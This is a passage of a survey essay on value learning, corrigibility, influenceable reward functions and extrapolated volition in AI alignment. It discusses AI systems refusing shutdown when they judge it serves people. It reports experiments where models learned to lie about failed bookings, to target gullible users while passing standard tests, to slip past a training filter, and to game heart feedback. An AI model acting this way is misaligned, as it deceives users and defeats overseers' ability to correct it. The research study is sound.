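Suppose the residents do want a wood, a football ground or allotments. The system can then give them nearly 1, compared with 0.6 if they switch it off, so refusing to be switched off gives them more of what they want. The system could be mistaken about this, but Vendrov expects more capable systems to make fewer such mistakes. He concludes that fully updated deference is mostly a problem of leaving the true values out of those the system considers, and that it should otherwise shrink as systems improve.

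He acknowledges an important exception. Developers may select systems more for effective action than for accurate beliefs, because effective systems are more competitive. A system could then be very capable and still be wrong about what would be lost if it were shut down.

A reader's reply raises a deeper problem. Whether a belief about value counts as mistaken depends partly on the target the designers gave the system, T. If T differs from V, better reasoning will only bring U closer to the wrong target, so a more capable system will pursue that target more accurately and see no mistake to correct.

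Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, accepts Vendrov's main point. A toddler in a rage may wish its parents dead, but parents who cared about the toddler wouldn't grant the wish. A system that had correctly learned people's values might likewise refuse a foolish order. Shah calls such a system "aligned but not corrigible", where corrigible means open to correction and shutdown.

Shah also thinks a well-specified system would keep learning for a very long time. If it had a billion years to use the universe's resources, a delay of a thousand years would lose about a millionth of the total. The delay would be worthwhile if it had more than a one-in-a-million chance of doubling the value of the outcome. This weakens the impression from small examples that a system would ask two questions and then act. But extra time only helps if the system correctly interprets what it observes.

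Another reader objects to the example's account of shutdown, because people who switch off a system could build a better one instead of managing alone. If the town's residents expected a corrected system to achieve 0.99, switching off the old one would beat the 0.98 it expects from staying on. This makes deference more plausible than it was with the original figure of 0.6. But the old system has to believe that its replacement would serve the residents better. A system that gives no probability to the meadow would expect 0 from a replacement that preserved the meadow.

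### A dispute about misspecification

Paul Christiano explains why the two sides often seem to talk past each other. Many researchers want systems to accept correction because they doubt that anyone can write a learning procedure that finds the right values, even with unlimited data. Making a system uncertain about values doesn't remove the need for such a procedure, because once the system has seen all the evidence, it acts on whatever its procedure concludes. Christiano therefore considers fully updated deference a good argument against using uncertainty to avoid the problem of misspecification, but not an argument that value learning must fail.

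Shah puts the emphasis elsewhere. He doesn't find fully updated deference very compelling, but he sees two other obstacles to relying on value uncertainty:

- **The range of possible values:** it is hard to guarantee that the range includes the true values with a meaningful probability.
- **The interpretation of evidence:** a system has to assume how likely people would be to act as they do under each possible set of values, because behaviour alone can't settle this, as Armstrong and Mindermann showed.

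Even with a very broad prior, the system needs an assumption about how values lead to behaviour. Vendrov suggests including every utility function that a computer program could express, but a commenter asks how the system would work out what each one implies about human behaviour. Without an answer, the system would have no reliable way to find the true values, even if the prior included them.

Shah adds that he doesn't work on assistance games, partly because developers create current systems by training neural networks. Training rewards certain behaviour on certain inputs, but developers can't use it to specify that the resulting program should reason about its uncertainty over human values. Several programs might behave equally well in training, and only some would reason this way. When Yudkowsky made a similar point, Russell replied that future systems might combine learning with parts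 that people program directly, as game-playing systems already combine it with search.

If T is right, a fully informed system may refuse to be switched off, but it does so in people's interests. If T is wrong, the system eventually stops deferring while still pursuing the wrong values. Deference doesn't correct T in either case, so it can't replace a sound learning procedure.

Deference may still be useful for a long time before the system has learned all it can. As in the off-switch game, the modelled agents in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) typically consult a person more often when they are less certain. A system with much to learn can therefore give people a chance to object to many of its bad plans. Christiano reports that Russell hopes cognitive science can improve models of people as quickly as AI systems advance, so that designers always have a good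 enough account of human values for the systems they are building. Christiano finds this mostly plausible if the approach has to last only a short time, or if AI systems do much of the cognitive science. But designers would have to install each improvement in the system, and a system that is already confident in its current target could resist the change.

### Deference that doesn't depend on doubt

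Carey recommends a small shutdown module, simple enough for programmers to verify, that can override the rest of the system. The system should have no incentive to remove the module and a slight incentive to keep it, even if its values, its prior or its understanding of its own actions contain large errors. This would limit what the programmers had to get right, but the failed repairs in Carey's game show how hard it is to design those incentives.

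Other researchers have tried to design goals with this property. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) starts from the observation that almost any goal gives a system a reason to prevent people from changing it. The proposed remedy, as its companion post *defining corrigible and useful goals* explains, lets the system reject a change without giving anything up, so it has no reason to resist in ways that would require a sacrifice. A small bonus then makes accepting the change more attractive than rejecting it. So far the supporting experiments use only simple grid worlds. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes a proposal by the philosopher Elliott Thornley to give a system incomplete preferences, so that it would be neutral between running for a longer and a shorter time. Neither design requires the system to be uncertain about what people value.

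The most detailed of these proposals is Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025). The system's goal has five parts, in order of priority: deferring to people, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. The system gains 1 point on the deference score if it waits for a person's decision and loses 1 if it acts without waiting. Nayebi gives this score so much weight that no possible gain on the task can make up for the loss. He proves that in a game with a single decision, the best policy is always to wait for the person, even if the system is certain about the task and the person sometimes makes mistakes.

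In the empty land example, this would let the residents save their meadow even though the system had never considered it. But they would have to understand each proposal well enough to refuse the bad ones, and Nayebi's proof that people benefit on average assumes they do. The system would also have to ask about every action, which could make it slow and tiresome to use.

Nayebi accepts that designers would probably have to learn some of the five scores from data. He proves that in the single-decision game, small errors in the total score lead to only a small chance of unsafe behaviour. But the proof requires the error to be small for every possible course of events, and a low average error in testing can't establish that. A planner might find a rare action that the learned score wrongly counts as deferring.

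## Could a value learner change people to make their values easier to satisfy?

A value learner could do this if its target depends on what people say or come to want, because it could then raise its score by changing their wishes. A fixed rule, such as a ban on heroin, doesn't have this loophole because it stays the same whatever people want. In the heroin story, the system turned to advertising only once the ban depended on whether people had agreed to take the drug.

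### Asking or persuading

Suppose an assistant helps Ines fill her free evenings for a month. She wants either to watch television series (wish A) or to learn the violin (wish B), and the assistant considers the two equally likely. It is very good at finding series, so fulfilling A is worth 10 points. It teaches the violin badly, so fulfilling B is worth only 3. Fulfilling a wish she doesn't have is worth 0. The assistant's score depends on what she wants at the end of the month.

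If the assistant asks what she wants and provides it, it expects 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 3 = 6.5 points. If it loses only 1 point by persuading her to want series, it gets 10 − 1 = 9, so it persuades her. Knowing her better increases the gain from persuasion. If the assistant were certain she wanted to play the violin, it would gain 6 points by persuading her instead of 2.5.

This can happen without the assistant being wrong about anything. Its estimate, U, can match the formal target, T, exactly, because the assistant has changed T. Asking for her approval at the end of the month wouldn't reveal a problem either, since by then she does want series.

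The result changes if the score depends on what she wanted at the start. Persuading her and then showing her series now scores 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 − 1 = 4, so the assistant does better by asking.

In *User maximization*, Yudkowsky describes the same mistake in a system that maximizes the probability that it carries out its user's instructions. If the instructions are a variable the system can affect, its designers have in effect told it to get easier instructions.

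### When an agent can rig what it learns

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyses agents that learn their reward function while acting on it. In its main example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as its goal. Succeeding as a banker gives a reward of 10, and succeeding as a doctor gives a reward of 1.

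A learning process is uninfluenceable if the agent's actions can reveal the right reward function but not affect it. Each possible environment μ then fixes how probable each reward function R is, and the agent only learns which environment it is in. After a history h of actions and observations,

P(R | h) = sum over all μ of P(R | μ) × P(μ | h)

A learning process is unriggable if the agent's actions can't change the average reward function it expects to end up with, and riggable otherwise.

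If the child knows that its parents agree, the process is uninfluenceable, because the child will get the same answer whichever parent it asks. If the child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor", the process is riggable, because the child chooses its goal by choosing whom to ask. The process is unriggable but still influenceable if each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other. The child then has an even chance of each career whichever parent it asks, but when the parents disagree, its choice of parent determines the career.

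Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable process can still go badly wrong. Armstrong and colleagues imagine a chess program that plays white or black depending on a coin toss. Before the toss, it can swap its goal so that it is rewarded when its opponent wins. White and black are still equally likely to be the colour whose win is rewarded, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the program makes the swap.

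They also prove a partial converse. For any unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one, possibly over a larger set of environments, that leads to the same best behaviour. But this equivalent process can have very strange goals, so protecting a target from influence doesn't make it a good one. In the version with independent parents, if both would say "banker", the equivalent process's reward is one and a half times the banker reward minus half the doctor reward.

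Rigging can also make the agent worse off by every reward function it is considering. Suppose the child loses 1 point under both rewards by asking the mother, and knows she will say "banker" and the father "doctor". The child asks her and scores 10 − 1 = 9, whereas asking the father would score 1. But asking her has left the child with 9 instead of 10 by the banker reward, and 0 instead of 1 by the doctor reward. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never accepts a guaranteed loss of this kind. Every riggable process leads to such a loss under some relabelling of its reward functions.

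A riggable agent may also refuse to ask. In a grid-world version, the agent knows that both parents would say "doctor", but it gives each reward half weight until it asks. It therefore asks neither parent and collects the banker's money, which it values at 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. It scores −0.1 on the doctor reward, which either parent would have confirmed. The off-switch argument, that an uncertain system gains by asking, assumes that the answer can't change what the system is trying to achieve.

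### Whose wishes count when wishes change?

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows that choosing which of a person's wishes to serve is often much harder than in the example of Ines, where her original wish seems the obvious choice. In the paper, Alice tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, and later tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. Someone has to decide which of the two instructions the assistant should obey.

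Two of their other examples show what can go wrong. Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but if a recommender system shows them to him, he becomes a believer and wants more. The first exposure is worth −100 to him and each later one is worth 100, so converting him scores higher over three or more steps. In the other example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek has a great ambition to be a poet but would hate being one.

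Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, which differ mainly in whose wishes are used to judge each step.

| Objective | Wishes that count | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at each step | The system converts Bob, because his later approval outweighs his first objection |
| Final reward | Those the person has at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing, so a single step is enough to make converting Bob worthwhile |
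| Initial reward | Those the person had at the start | The system ignores later changes of mind, and it makes Derek a poet |
| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had at each step without the system | The system can't help people improve their wishes beyond this, and it can still make Derek a poet |
| Constrained real-time reward | Current ones, provided the system leaves their development unchanged | Often the system may do nothing at all |
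| Myopic reward | Current ones, ignoring all later steps | The system still offers clickbait, and it is less capable |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designers consider correct | The designers may choose badly, and the system may still lead people away from that set |
| Unambiguous benefit (ParetoUD) | All those the person could come to have, none of which may favour inaction over the system | Often only inaction qualifies, as with Bob |

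They compare recommender systems trained on clicks to the real-time objective, since each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. RLHF is closer to the final objective, because raters judge an answer after reading it, and by then it may have persuaded them.

Shortening the time over which a system plans doesn't solve the problem. It rules out slow forms of influence and leaves the system less time to benefit from influence, but it also keeps the system from accounting for long-term harm. For example, a recommender that looks only one step ahead keeps choosing clickbait because clickbait gets attention immediately and the loss of trust comes later. With a longer horizon, the system could learn to avoid clickbait, but it could also learn that it benefits from converting Bob.

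Carroll and colleagues also observe that the same mathematical structure can describe influence we would welcome. If we replace the conspiracy theories with piano lessons for a child who hates practising but comes to love music, the numbers can stay the same. Designers therefore can't determine which changes are legitimate from the numbers and have to judge for themselves.

These examples are tiny and show only that each objective can fail. But Carroll and colleagues assume that the system knows exactly what each possible version of a person wants and how its actions change those wants, so better value learning would not remove the difficulty.

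### Language models that worked on their users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what a language model learns when training rewards its users' approval. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to avoid harm. Other language models played the users and rated each conversation good or bad. After each round, Williams and colleagues trained the model towards the approved replies and away from the others.

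In one setting, a user asked for help booking a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to disapprove when the model admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to make the user doubt the trip, for example by bringing up the weather in New York. When it raised doubts, the model was changing a wish it couldn't fulfil, as Ines's assistant did.

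In another setting, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead. This benefited the model because the simulated users enjoyed the experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. Williams and colleagues accept that this is unrealistic for users in general. In a third setting, users resembling therapy patients already wanted to do something harmful and approved of encouragement, so the model exploited that wish.

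They then made only 2 per cent of the therapy users susceptible. The background descriptions of these users implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the other users seemed independent. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the susceptible users and to give everyone else suitable advice. It could still identify the susceptible users when the descriptions didn't say they were gullible. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this model and the original, presumably because the tests contained few of the cues that triggered the behaviour.

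Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. They added ordinary safety data, up to 75 per cent of the training data, which barely reduced the harm in the therapy setting but improved the model's scores on the standard tests. They also had a second language model filter harmful conversations out of the training data. This often helped, but in the booking task the model stopped lying that bookings had succeeded and instead steered users away from booking, a nearby strategy that the filter missed.

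The experiment shows that a model can learn during training to identify users whose feedback rewards manipulation, if a few of them exist. It can't show how common such users are, because the simulated users gave that kind of feedback.

### What happens with real users

Researchers at Meta have tested similar training on the public. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which chatbot messages would receive a heart, and used it to train a language model alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live trial with at least a million prompts for each version, the version most strongly optimized for hearts received 28 per cent more of them than the baseline, but its helpfulness score fell by 16 per cent.

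Users often give a heart as they end a conversation, and the model learned to end conversations. The share of messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72 to 2.8 per cent, and in some conversations the model said goodbye at every turn. This loophole is fairly harmless, but the largest gains in hearts came in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where influence over people could matter more. Han and colleagues didn't test whether the model changed what users wanted.

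Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for such effects in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude. These included the risk of leading people to false beliefs, to value judgements that weren't really their own, or to actions that conflicted with their values. The most common severe risk, distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, they gave a thumbs-up more often than average when the risk was moderate or severe. A reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers also sometimes scored the riskier answer higher.

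Sharma and colleagues found people who had sent messages written by Claude and regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me". They found no confirmed case in which Claude had distorted someone's value judgements. However, their method could detect this only if the person recognized the harm in the same conversation, and someone whose values have changed may not see the change as harmful.

Experiments provide better evidence that chatbots can change what people want:

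- *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports two experiments in which people who had shared their emotions with an AI became more likely to choose an AI over a human next time. They made that choice straight afterwards, so these two experiments can't show that the change lasts.
- *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) followed people over 20 daily sessions. The effects depended on how strongly the researchers had made the model seek a relationship and on how long people had used it.
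- In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people who had talked to a sycophantic model rated themselves 13 per cent more likely to use it again for similar questions.
- *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports the effect in its title, which would give people a further reason to return to the AI.

A system trained to be chosen again would gain from all of these changes. But in these experiments, the researchers either decided how the chatbot behaved or just had people use it. They didn't train a system on people's later approval to see whether it would learn to change them. The evidence is therefore clearer that such a system could change people, and would have an incentive to, than that it would learn to do so.

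### What the remedies give up

The most direct remedy is to tie the target to attitudes that the system can't influence. In an example from Armstrong and colleagues, an agent told to maximize the reward that someone wrote in an envelope an hour ago can't influence its target. If the target is instead whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, the agent can write the message itself. A third version uses what people would have written if they had never switched the agent on. The agent can still tamper with the envelope, but it gains nothing, because its own message isn't evidence of what they would have written.

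In the grid world, this counterfactual version removed both the rigging and the refusal to ask. But its designers have to define terms like "asking" and "parent" precisely and correctly in advance. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while the system runs. Protecting the target from manipulation therefore also prevents people from correcting errors in it.

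Past attitudes aren't free of influence either. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) shows that designers can train raters, or change the questions they see, so that their choices better fit the model the learning algorithm assumes. This is meant to make learning more accurate, but it also makes the evidence depend partly on how designers collect it.

A fixed target also excludes good changes in a person's values. Ines may discover in the second week that she hates the violin, and an assistant tied to her original wish would keep offering lessons. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) argues that anchoring people to their current values can prevent the transformative experiences through which values often change. Designers could update the target only for legitimate changes, but *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) finds that people's moral preferences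 shift for different reasons, some of which may be real reconsideration and others mere inconsistency. To tell these apart, designers would need to know what caused each shift.

Another approach lets the system respond to people's wishes but removes its reason to change them. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) describes a person blocking a short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short path. The modified agent plans as if the person would stay put whatever it did, so pushing has no benefit and it takes the long way round. Ines's assistant would plan as if nothing it did could change her wish, so it would have no reason to persuade her. But it would also have no reason to avoid changing her wish by accident, for instance by suggesting so many series that she lost interest in the violin.

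*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes a budget for influence. The method compares how a person's preferences develop with the system to how they would develop under a baseline policy, then limits both the size of any single shift and the total. This allows some change and would catch large effects, including accidental ones. The designers still have to choose the baseline and a way to measure the difference. The budget is also a kind of prohibition, so a capable system would search for the shift that raises its score most while still measuring as small. Persuading Ines to drop the violin might use very little of the budget but matter a great deal to her.

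Designers could also choose wishes that people don't yet have, such as those they would have if they knew more and had thought for longer. Carroll and colleagues class this as a privileged reward. The assistant would then gain much less by persuading the real Ines, though it might still be able to influence the hypothetical Ines whose wishes it consults.

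## What would change if the target were what people would want on reflection?

A target based on reflection could correct mistakes in what people want now, including mistakes nobody has noticed. It might also be far shorter than a full account of human values. But the system would still have to estimate what people would conclude, and its designers would have to define reflection, which may have no single right definition.

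### Fred and the two boxes

Suppose Fred asks for box A because he believes it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) distinguishes Fred's decision to take box A from his volition, which is to have box B, since he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. A system that perfectly modeled Fred's requests would give him box A and leave him disappointed.

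Another of Yudkowsky's examples involves a mistake that isn't about simple facts. Fred decides to kill Steve because he hates him, though he says it's because Steve hurts people. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If his hatred faded, he would be horrified by what he had wanted, so Yudkowsky doesn't count the killing as part of Fred's volition.

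More data about Fred's decisions wouldn't show either mistake, just as more receipts wouldn't show that the family regrets buying sweets. If the target were what the family would want after thinking about its shopping, that regret would count against buying them.

Reasoning about what someone else would want on reflection is dangerous between people. Yudkowsky thinks that if a friend has heard your argument and still disagrees, you should accept their decision, because people are bad at extrapolating and too ready to interfere in other people's lives. He thinks a very powerful system needs different precautions, because warning Fred that his wish would kill him and then granting it wouldn't help him.

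### Whose wishes, and improved how?

Yudkowsky proposed that a very advanced system should do what humanity would want on reflection, to the extent that people's wishes would then agree. He called this coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). To find it, the system needs an extrapolation procedure, a rule for working out from facts about actual people what they would want if they knew more, thought longer and were more like the people they wished to be.

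The procedure starts from everyone now alive. A later restatement, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, includes young children and people who have never heard of AI, because ignoring people who can't object would be unfair. It leaves out animals' wishes because giving animals a say from the start could make a mistake permanent. If people would decide on reflection that animals deserve protection, the result will protect them anyway.

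The same argument could justify starting from the system's builders alone, since they too might decide on reflection to consider everyone else. Arbital therefore also appeals to fairness and to the need for a group that everyone can agree on in advance. A commenter there doubts that "everyone alive" is such an obvious choice. Others might want to include future generations or give more weight to influential people. Giving everyone an equal share would also greatly reduce the influence of the researchers, investors and regulators whose cooperation the project needs.

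The 2004 version then imagines people improved in four ways:

- They know more, as Fred would if he knew where the diamond was.
- They think faster, or for longer, and so find better ways to get what they want.
- They are more the people they wish they were, as Fred would be without his hatred.
- They have "grown up farther together", because someone who made every decision alone in a padded cell would develop differently from someone living among other people.

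Arbital reduces reflection to knowing more facts, considering more arguments, and having more self-knowledge and some extra self-control. It acknowledges that self-control raises the question of which parts of a person should control the others.

### Combining the results

Under Yudkowsky's proposal, a strong and clear preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak and confused one held by 60 per cent. Arbital suggests that a minority who cared deeply about animals could protect them, provided that most other people gained little from harming them. It mentions a bargaining "parliament", proposed by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, as a way to weigh such preferences. In 2023, Yudkowsky accepted Thomas Cederborg's objection that the original version of the proposal could give enormous power to a few people who want to harm others.

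The system should mostly leave things alone where people would still disagree after reflection. Nearly everyone might want not to be turned into paperclips, while people might disagree about pizza toppings, so the system should prevent the first and let people choose their own toppings.

One person's extrapolated volition can also be unpredictable, which Yudkowsky calls "spread", or contradictory, which he calls "muddle". An example of muddle is someone who would want a banana only while they didn't have one. He uses "distance" for how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now.

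He suggests that the system should require much stronger evidence to bring something about than to prevent it. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we couldn't understand. That may not justify filling people's lives with it, but it is probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes. If the results are too unpredictable or contradictory, the system should stop or ask its programmers instead of guessing.

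Later in the same essay, Yudkowsky became less sure that the first version of the procedure should include rules about how much agreement to require. If every change needed broad agreement, people might be unable to replace a bad rule.

According to Arbital, if a procedure found no agreement at all, even about the paperclips, its designers must have defined extrapolation badly, but they should not try a dozen definitions until one gives acceptable answers. The definition that passed would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were hidden, much as the programmers in the heroin story kept patching until they could no longer see what was wrong.

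### A procedure that can replace itself

The most important difference from an ordinary learned target is that people's reflection can apply to the extrapolation procedure itself. Yudkowsky wants the system to work out what procedure people would want, if any, and then rewrite or replace its own. The programmers' first attempt therefore doesn't have to be exactly right.

This is also why he starts with humanity as a whole instead of having the system give each person what they would want. A collective procedure could later switch to individual wishes. But a procedure that started with individual wishes would have no way to revise the rules for how people's wishes interact, so any mistake the programmers made in those rules would be permanent.

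Such a target might also reduce the harm from leaving out some human drives. Yudkowsky imagines that human psychology contains 245 drives and that programmers copy ten of them into a system. The system would ignore the other 235, even if people screamed. If the target is instead what people would want on reflection, the missing drives still affect the answer, because they are part of the people whose wishes the procedure extrapolates.

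The first procedure still has to be good enough to detect its own faults. If it misinterprets what it means for someone to know more, it may rely on the wrong hypothetical people's judgments about whether it needs correcting, and those people may approve of the procedure as it is.

Yudkowsky considers appointing a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no before the system acts. A judge with present-day values might reject real moral progress, just as many people in 1800 would have been horrified by the America of 2000, including its interracial marriages. But without a judge, people might not notice a disaster until it was too late. Yudkowsky leaves open whether a judge would be necessary.

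For these reasons, Arbital doesn't recommend CEV as the goal of anyone's first advanced AI system. It suggests building a system for a limited task first and perhaps using CEV for the second.

### Christiano's hypothetical person

"The people we wished we were" is not something a programmer can type in. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to replace such phrases with a mathematical definition. Indirect normativity is Bostrom's term for specifying a way to work out what is valuable, instead of specifying the values themselves. Christiano's version has three steps:

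1. Take a mathematical model of a particular person, such as the simplest program that reproduces a detailed record of how that person responds to what they see and hear.
2. Place the model in a precisely described hypothetical setting, with access to enormous computing power.
3. Let the person deliberate there, and define value as whatever they eventually decide it is.

Christiano thought that people facing a possible catastrophe should focus on surviving it and leave the philosophy to others who have more time. He didn't think the definition was an adequate solution, and he didn't want anyone to run an AI with it. But as far as he knew, it was the first precise goal that wouldn't obviously have terrible consequences if a system pursued it without restrictions. Because it is precise, critics can also say exactly where it goes wrong.

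Christiano complained that a complete table of Marta's responses wouldn't show which of them were errors. Under this definition, the designers choose one setting in which she can think for as long as she needs, and she identifies the errors herself. The model only has to predict what she would say, so it doesn't need to separate her values from her weaknesses. The designers still need a normative assumption, which is now that her conclusions in that setting are the ones to follow.

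This definition could also be short, because the complexity would come from the person. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) recommend theories of this general kind in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*.

### Acting on a definition nobody can compute

No computer could carry out such a deliberation in full. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares the definition to the number of primes below 2<sup>2<sup>100</sup></sup>, which is easy to define but too large to count. Mathematicians still know a lot about it. A standard theorem implies that roughly one in every 10<sup>30</sup> numbers below that limit is prime, so there are certainly more than a million such primes.

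A system could reason about the hypothetical person in a similar way. Without simulating any deliberation, it could be almost certain that the person would condemn killing everyone. In harder cases, it could assign probabilities to the possible verdicts. Christiano's *Indirect decision theory* defines the value of an outcome as how good he would judge it after idealized reflection, and the system maximizes the expected value.

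Suppose a system evaluates a plan to drain a marsh and build houses. It assigns a 70 per cent chance that the person would, on reflection, rate the plan at 10, and a 30 per cent chance that they would come to value the marsh and rate the plan at −40. The average is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 40 = −5, so the system looks for another site. To improve its estimate, it could study how people's views change when they visit marshes, learn about them or hear arguments on both sides.

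But −5 is still an estimate. T is now the verdict the hypothetical person would reach, and U is the system's current guess at it. Even if this T is closer to the intended values than a record of present wishes would be, U may be further from T than before. The shopping service can check its predictions against next week's receipts, but nobody has observed what a person concludes after a thousand years of thought. The system's guesses would be least accurate for the strange options that a strong search tends to find.

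A reflective target also gives people's objections less weight. A protest counts directly against a plan when the target is what people want now, but it is only evidence about what they would want on reflection. A system that wrongly expected people to change their minds could therefore dismiss the protest. Yudkowsky's higher standard for positive action would reduce this danger, but the system would have to judge for itself whether it had met the standard.

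The definition must also be right. The statistician George Box warned that all models are wrong, and *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* applies his warning to the mathematical model of a brain. A small error in the model might hardly affect an ordinary conversation but change the outcome of a very long deliberation. The error would be part of T unless the hypothetical person noticed and corrected it.

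### Is there one thing people would want?

Carlsmith (2021) raises a more basic problem in *On the limits of idealized values*, which examines the view that something is valuable for a person if an idealized version of that person would value it. If a machine's goal were written in one place in its program, we could make the machine better informed without changing the goal. But people's desires are mixed up with their beliefs and habits, so different ways of idealizing a person could produce different values.

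Suppose an altruist learns that reading a novel would turn her into an egoist, although it contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. Should her idealized self read it? She now thinks it would brainwash her, but afterwards she would think it had enlightened her. Carlsmith considers three ways to settle such questions and finds problems with all of them.

One option is to give the idealized person all the relevant information. But the order in which she learns things might affect what she ends up wanting, and facts alone may not be enough to resolve conflicts between her values. The idealized person might also be unrecognizable. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light for reasons the present Carlsmith can't understand.

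Another option is to rely on how people now want to be idealized, as Yudkowsky does when he appeals to the people we wish we were. However, people may be as conflicted about this as about everything else, and their present views on how to reflect could not be corrected. The remaining option is to ask how they would want to be idealized after being idealized, which is circular. Almost any procedure could pass this test, because someone brainwashed into caring only about paperclips might well approve of the brainwashing.

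One reply is that most reasonable procedures might lead to roughly the same values, though nobody knows whether they would. Carlsmith points out that even if they didn't, they could still agree on a good deal. None of his plausible idealized selves would want to devote the world to eating bricks or torturing cats, so doing either would be a mistake whichever self he consulted.

This reply suits CEV, which is meant to act only where people's results agree. Designers could also require agreement between different extrapolation procedures. But they would have to decide which procedures were reasonable, and the more they included, the less the system could do beyond preventing obvious disasters. If they chose a single procedure instead, a strong optimizer would pursue that procedure's answer as hard as if it were the only possible one.

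If the procedures for idealizing people don't converge, deferring to idealized selves could make someone with firm convictions lose what they care about to the arbitrary result of one procedure. Some people might argue that nothing is lost in that case, because no outcome is better than another. A reader of Carlsmith's essay objects that this holds only for people who are still unsure what they value.

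Carlsmith concludes that idealized selves can be useful advisers but have no final authority. A friend of his worried that his own idealized self might be like Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain, and Carlsmith replies that the friend could reject that self. On this view, people partly decide what to value as they go along, and until they have decided, there may be nothing for a system to predict. Similarly, Yudkowsky proposes that when humanity's future depends on choices it has not yet made, the system should keep the options open and wait.

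## Where could loopholes lie in the procedure that extrapolates people's values?

Loopholes could lie in any part of the procedure: the model of each person, the setting in which that person reflects, the choice of which arguments and options they see, the rule for combining different people's conclusions, or the method for predicting the result. Each part could produce an output that fits the definition but that people would reject. But such a fault becomes a loophole only if something selects for it.

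### Wrong answers and loopholes

Suppose the residents of the town with the empty land agree to follow what they would want after a year of reflection. The procedure that works this out has a small error in its model of human memory, which badly distorts the score it gives to one plan in a million. If the residents use it to judge a single ordinary plan, the error almost certainly won't matter. But if the system scores ten million plans and builds the one with the highest score, about ten of the scores will be badly distorted, and a plan whose score the error has inflated will probably win. An error that raised every score by the same amount would do no harm, however many plans the system scored.

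If a system's target is defined by what people would want in a hypothetical situation, the system has less reason to persuade actual people. But it can still find options that the hypothetical people would wrongly approve of, and if the definition lets it choose what the hypothetical people read or hear, it can influence them too.

### The order of arguments

Suppose someone has k open questions about what matters, such as how much animals count. If each question has two possible answers and the first argument they hear settles it, their reflection can end in 2<sup>k</sup> different places. Thirty questions give more than a billion end points. Whatever determines the order in which they hear the arguments can select among these end points by making thirty choices, without searching through them all.

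If the designers set the order by tossing coins, the result is arbitrary, but nobody has chosen it for its consequences. The danger arises when the system chooses the order and is scored on how well it satisfies the resulting values. Suppose it earns 1 point for one answer to each question and half a point for the other. With thirty questions, a random order earns 22.5 points on average, while the order that leads to the values easiest to satisfy earns 30. The child who chose a career by choosing which parent to ask was in the same position, and Armstrong and colleagues built their theory of riggable learning around that example, so it covers this case too.

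Real people often change their minds when they hear the other side, so the number of end points may be much smaller. But some real arguments could have large effects. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, discuss arguments that natural selection shaped some of our values in a way that gives us no good reason to trust them. Someone who meets such an argument early might stop giving special weight to their own children, and then answer every later question about families without giving them that weight. Someone who has already thought hard about families might reject the argument because of its conclusion. Dale and Saad recommend these arguments as test cases, because the arguments call for drastic changes to human values and an approach that can't handle them isn't a complete solution.

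One fix is to average the verdicts over many random orders, which removes any advantage from choosing the order. But the values reached through different orders may score outcomes on very different scales. If one order leads a person to care a million times more about a single thing, its verdict will dominate the average unless the designers find a way to put the results on a common scale.

Another repair is to act only where all the end points agree. In the simple model, they split evenly on every open question, so this leaves all k questions undecided. The system could still act on anything that doesn't depend on those questions, which might include a great deal, such as not forcing drugs on people.

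### Worlds that look too good

In a thought experiment by Stuart Armstrong, an evil AI system may only propose future worlds for people to inspect. Each world comes with a plan that will bring it about if people approve. The system would propose what Armstrong calls a siren world, which seems irresistible to anyone who inspects it but contains terrible suffering where they won't look. The system has plenty of room to hide the suffering because a whole world is far more complicated than any set of checks people could make.

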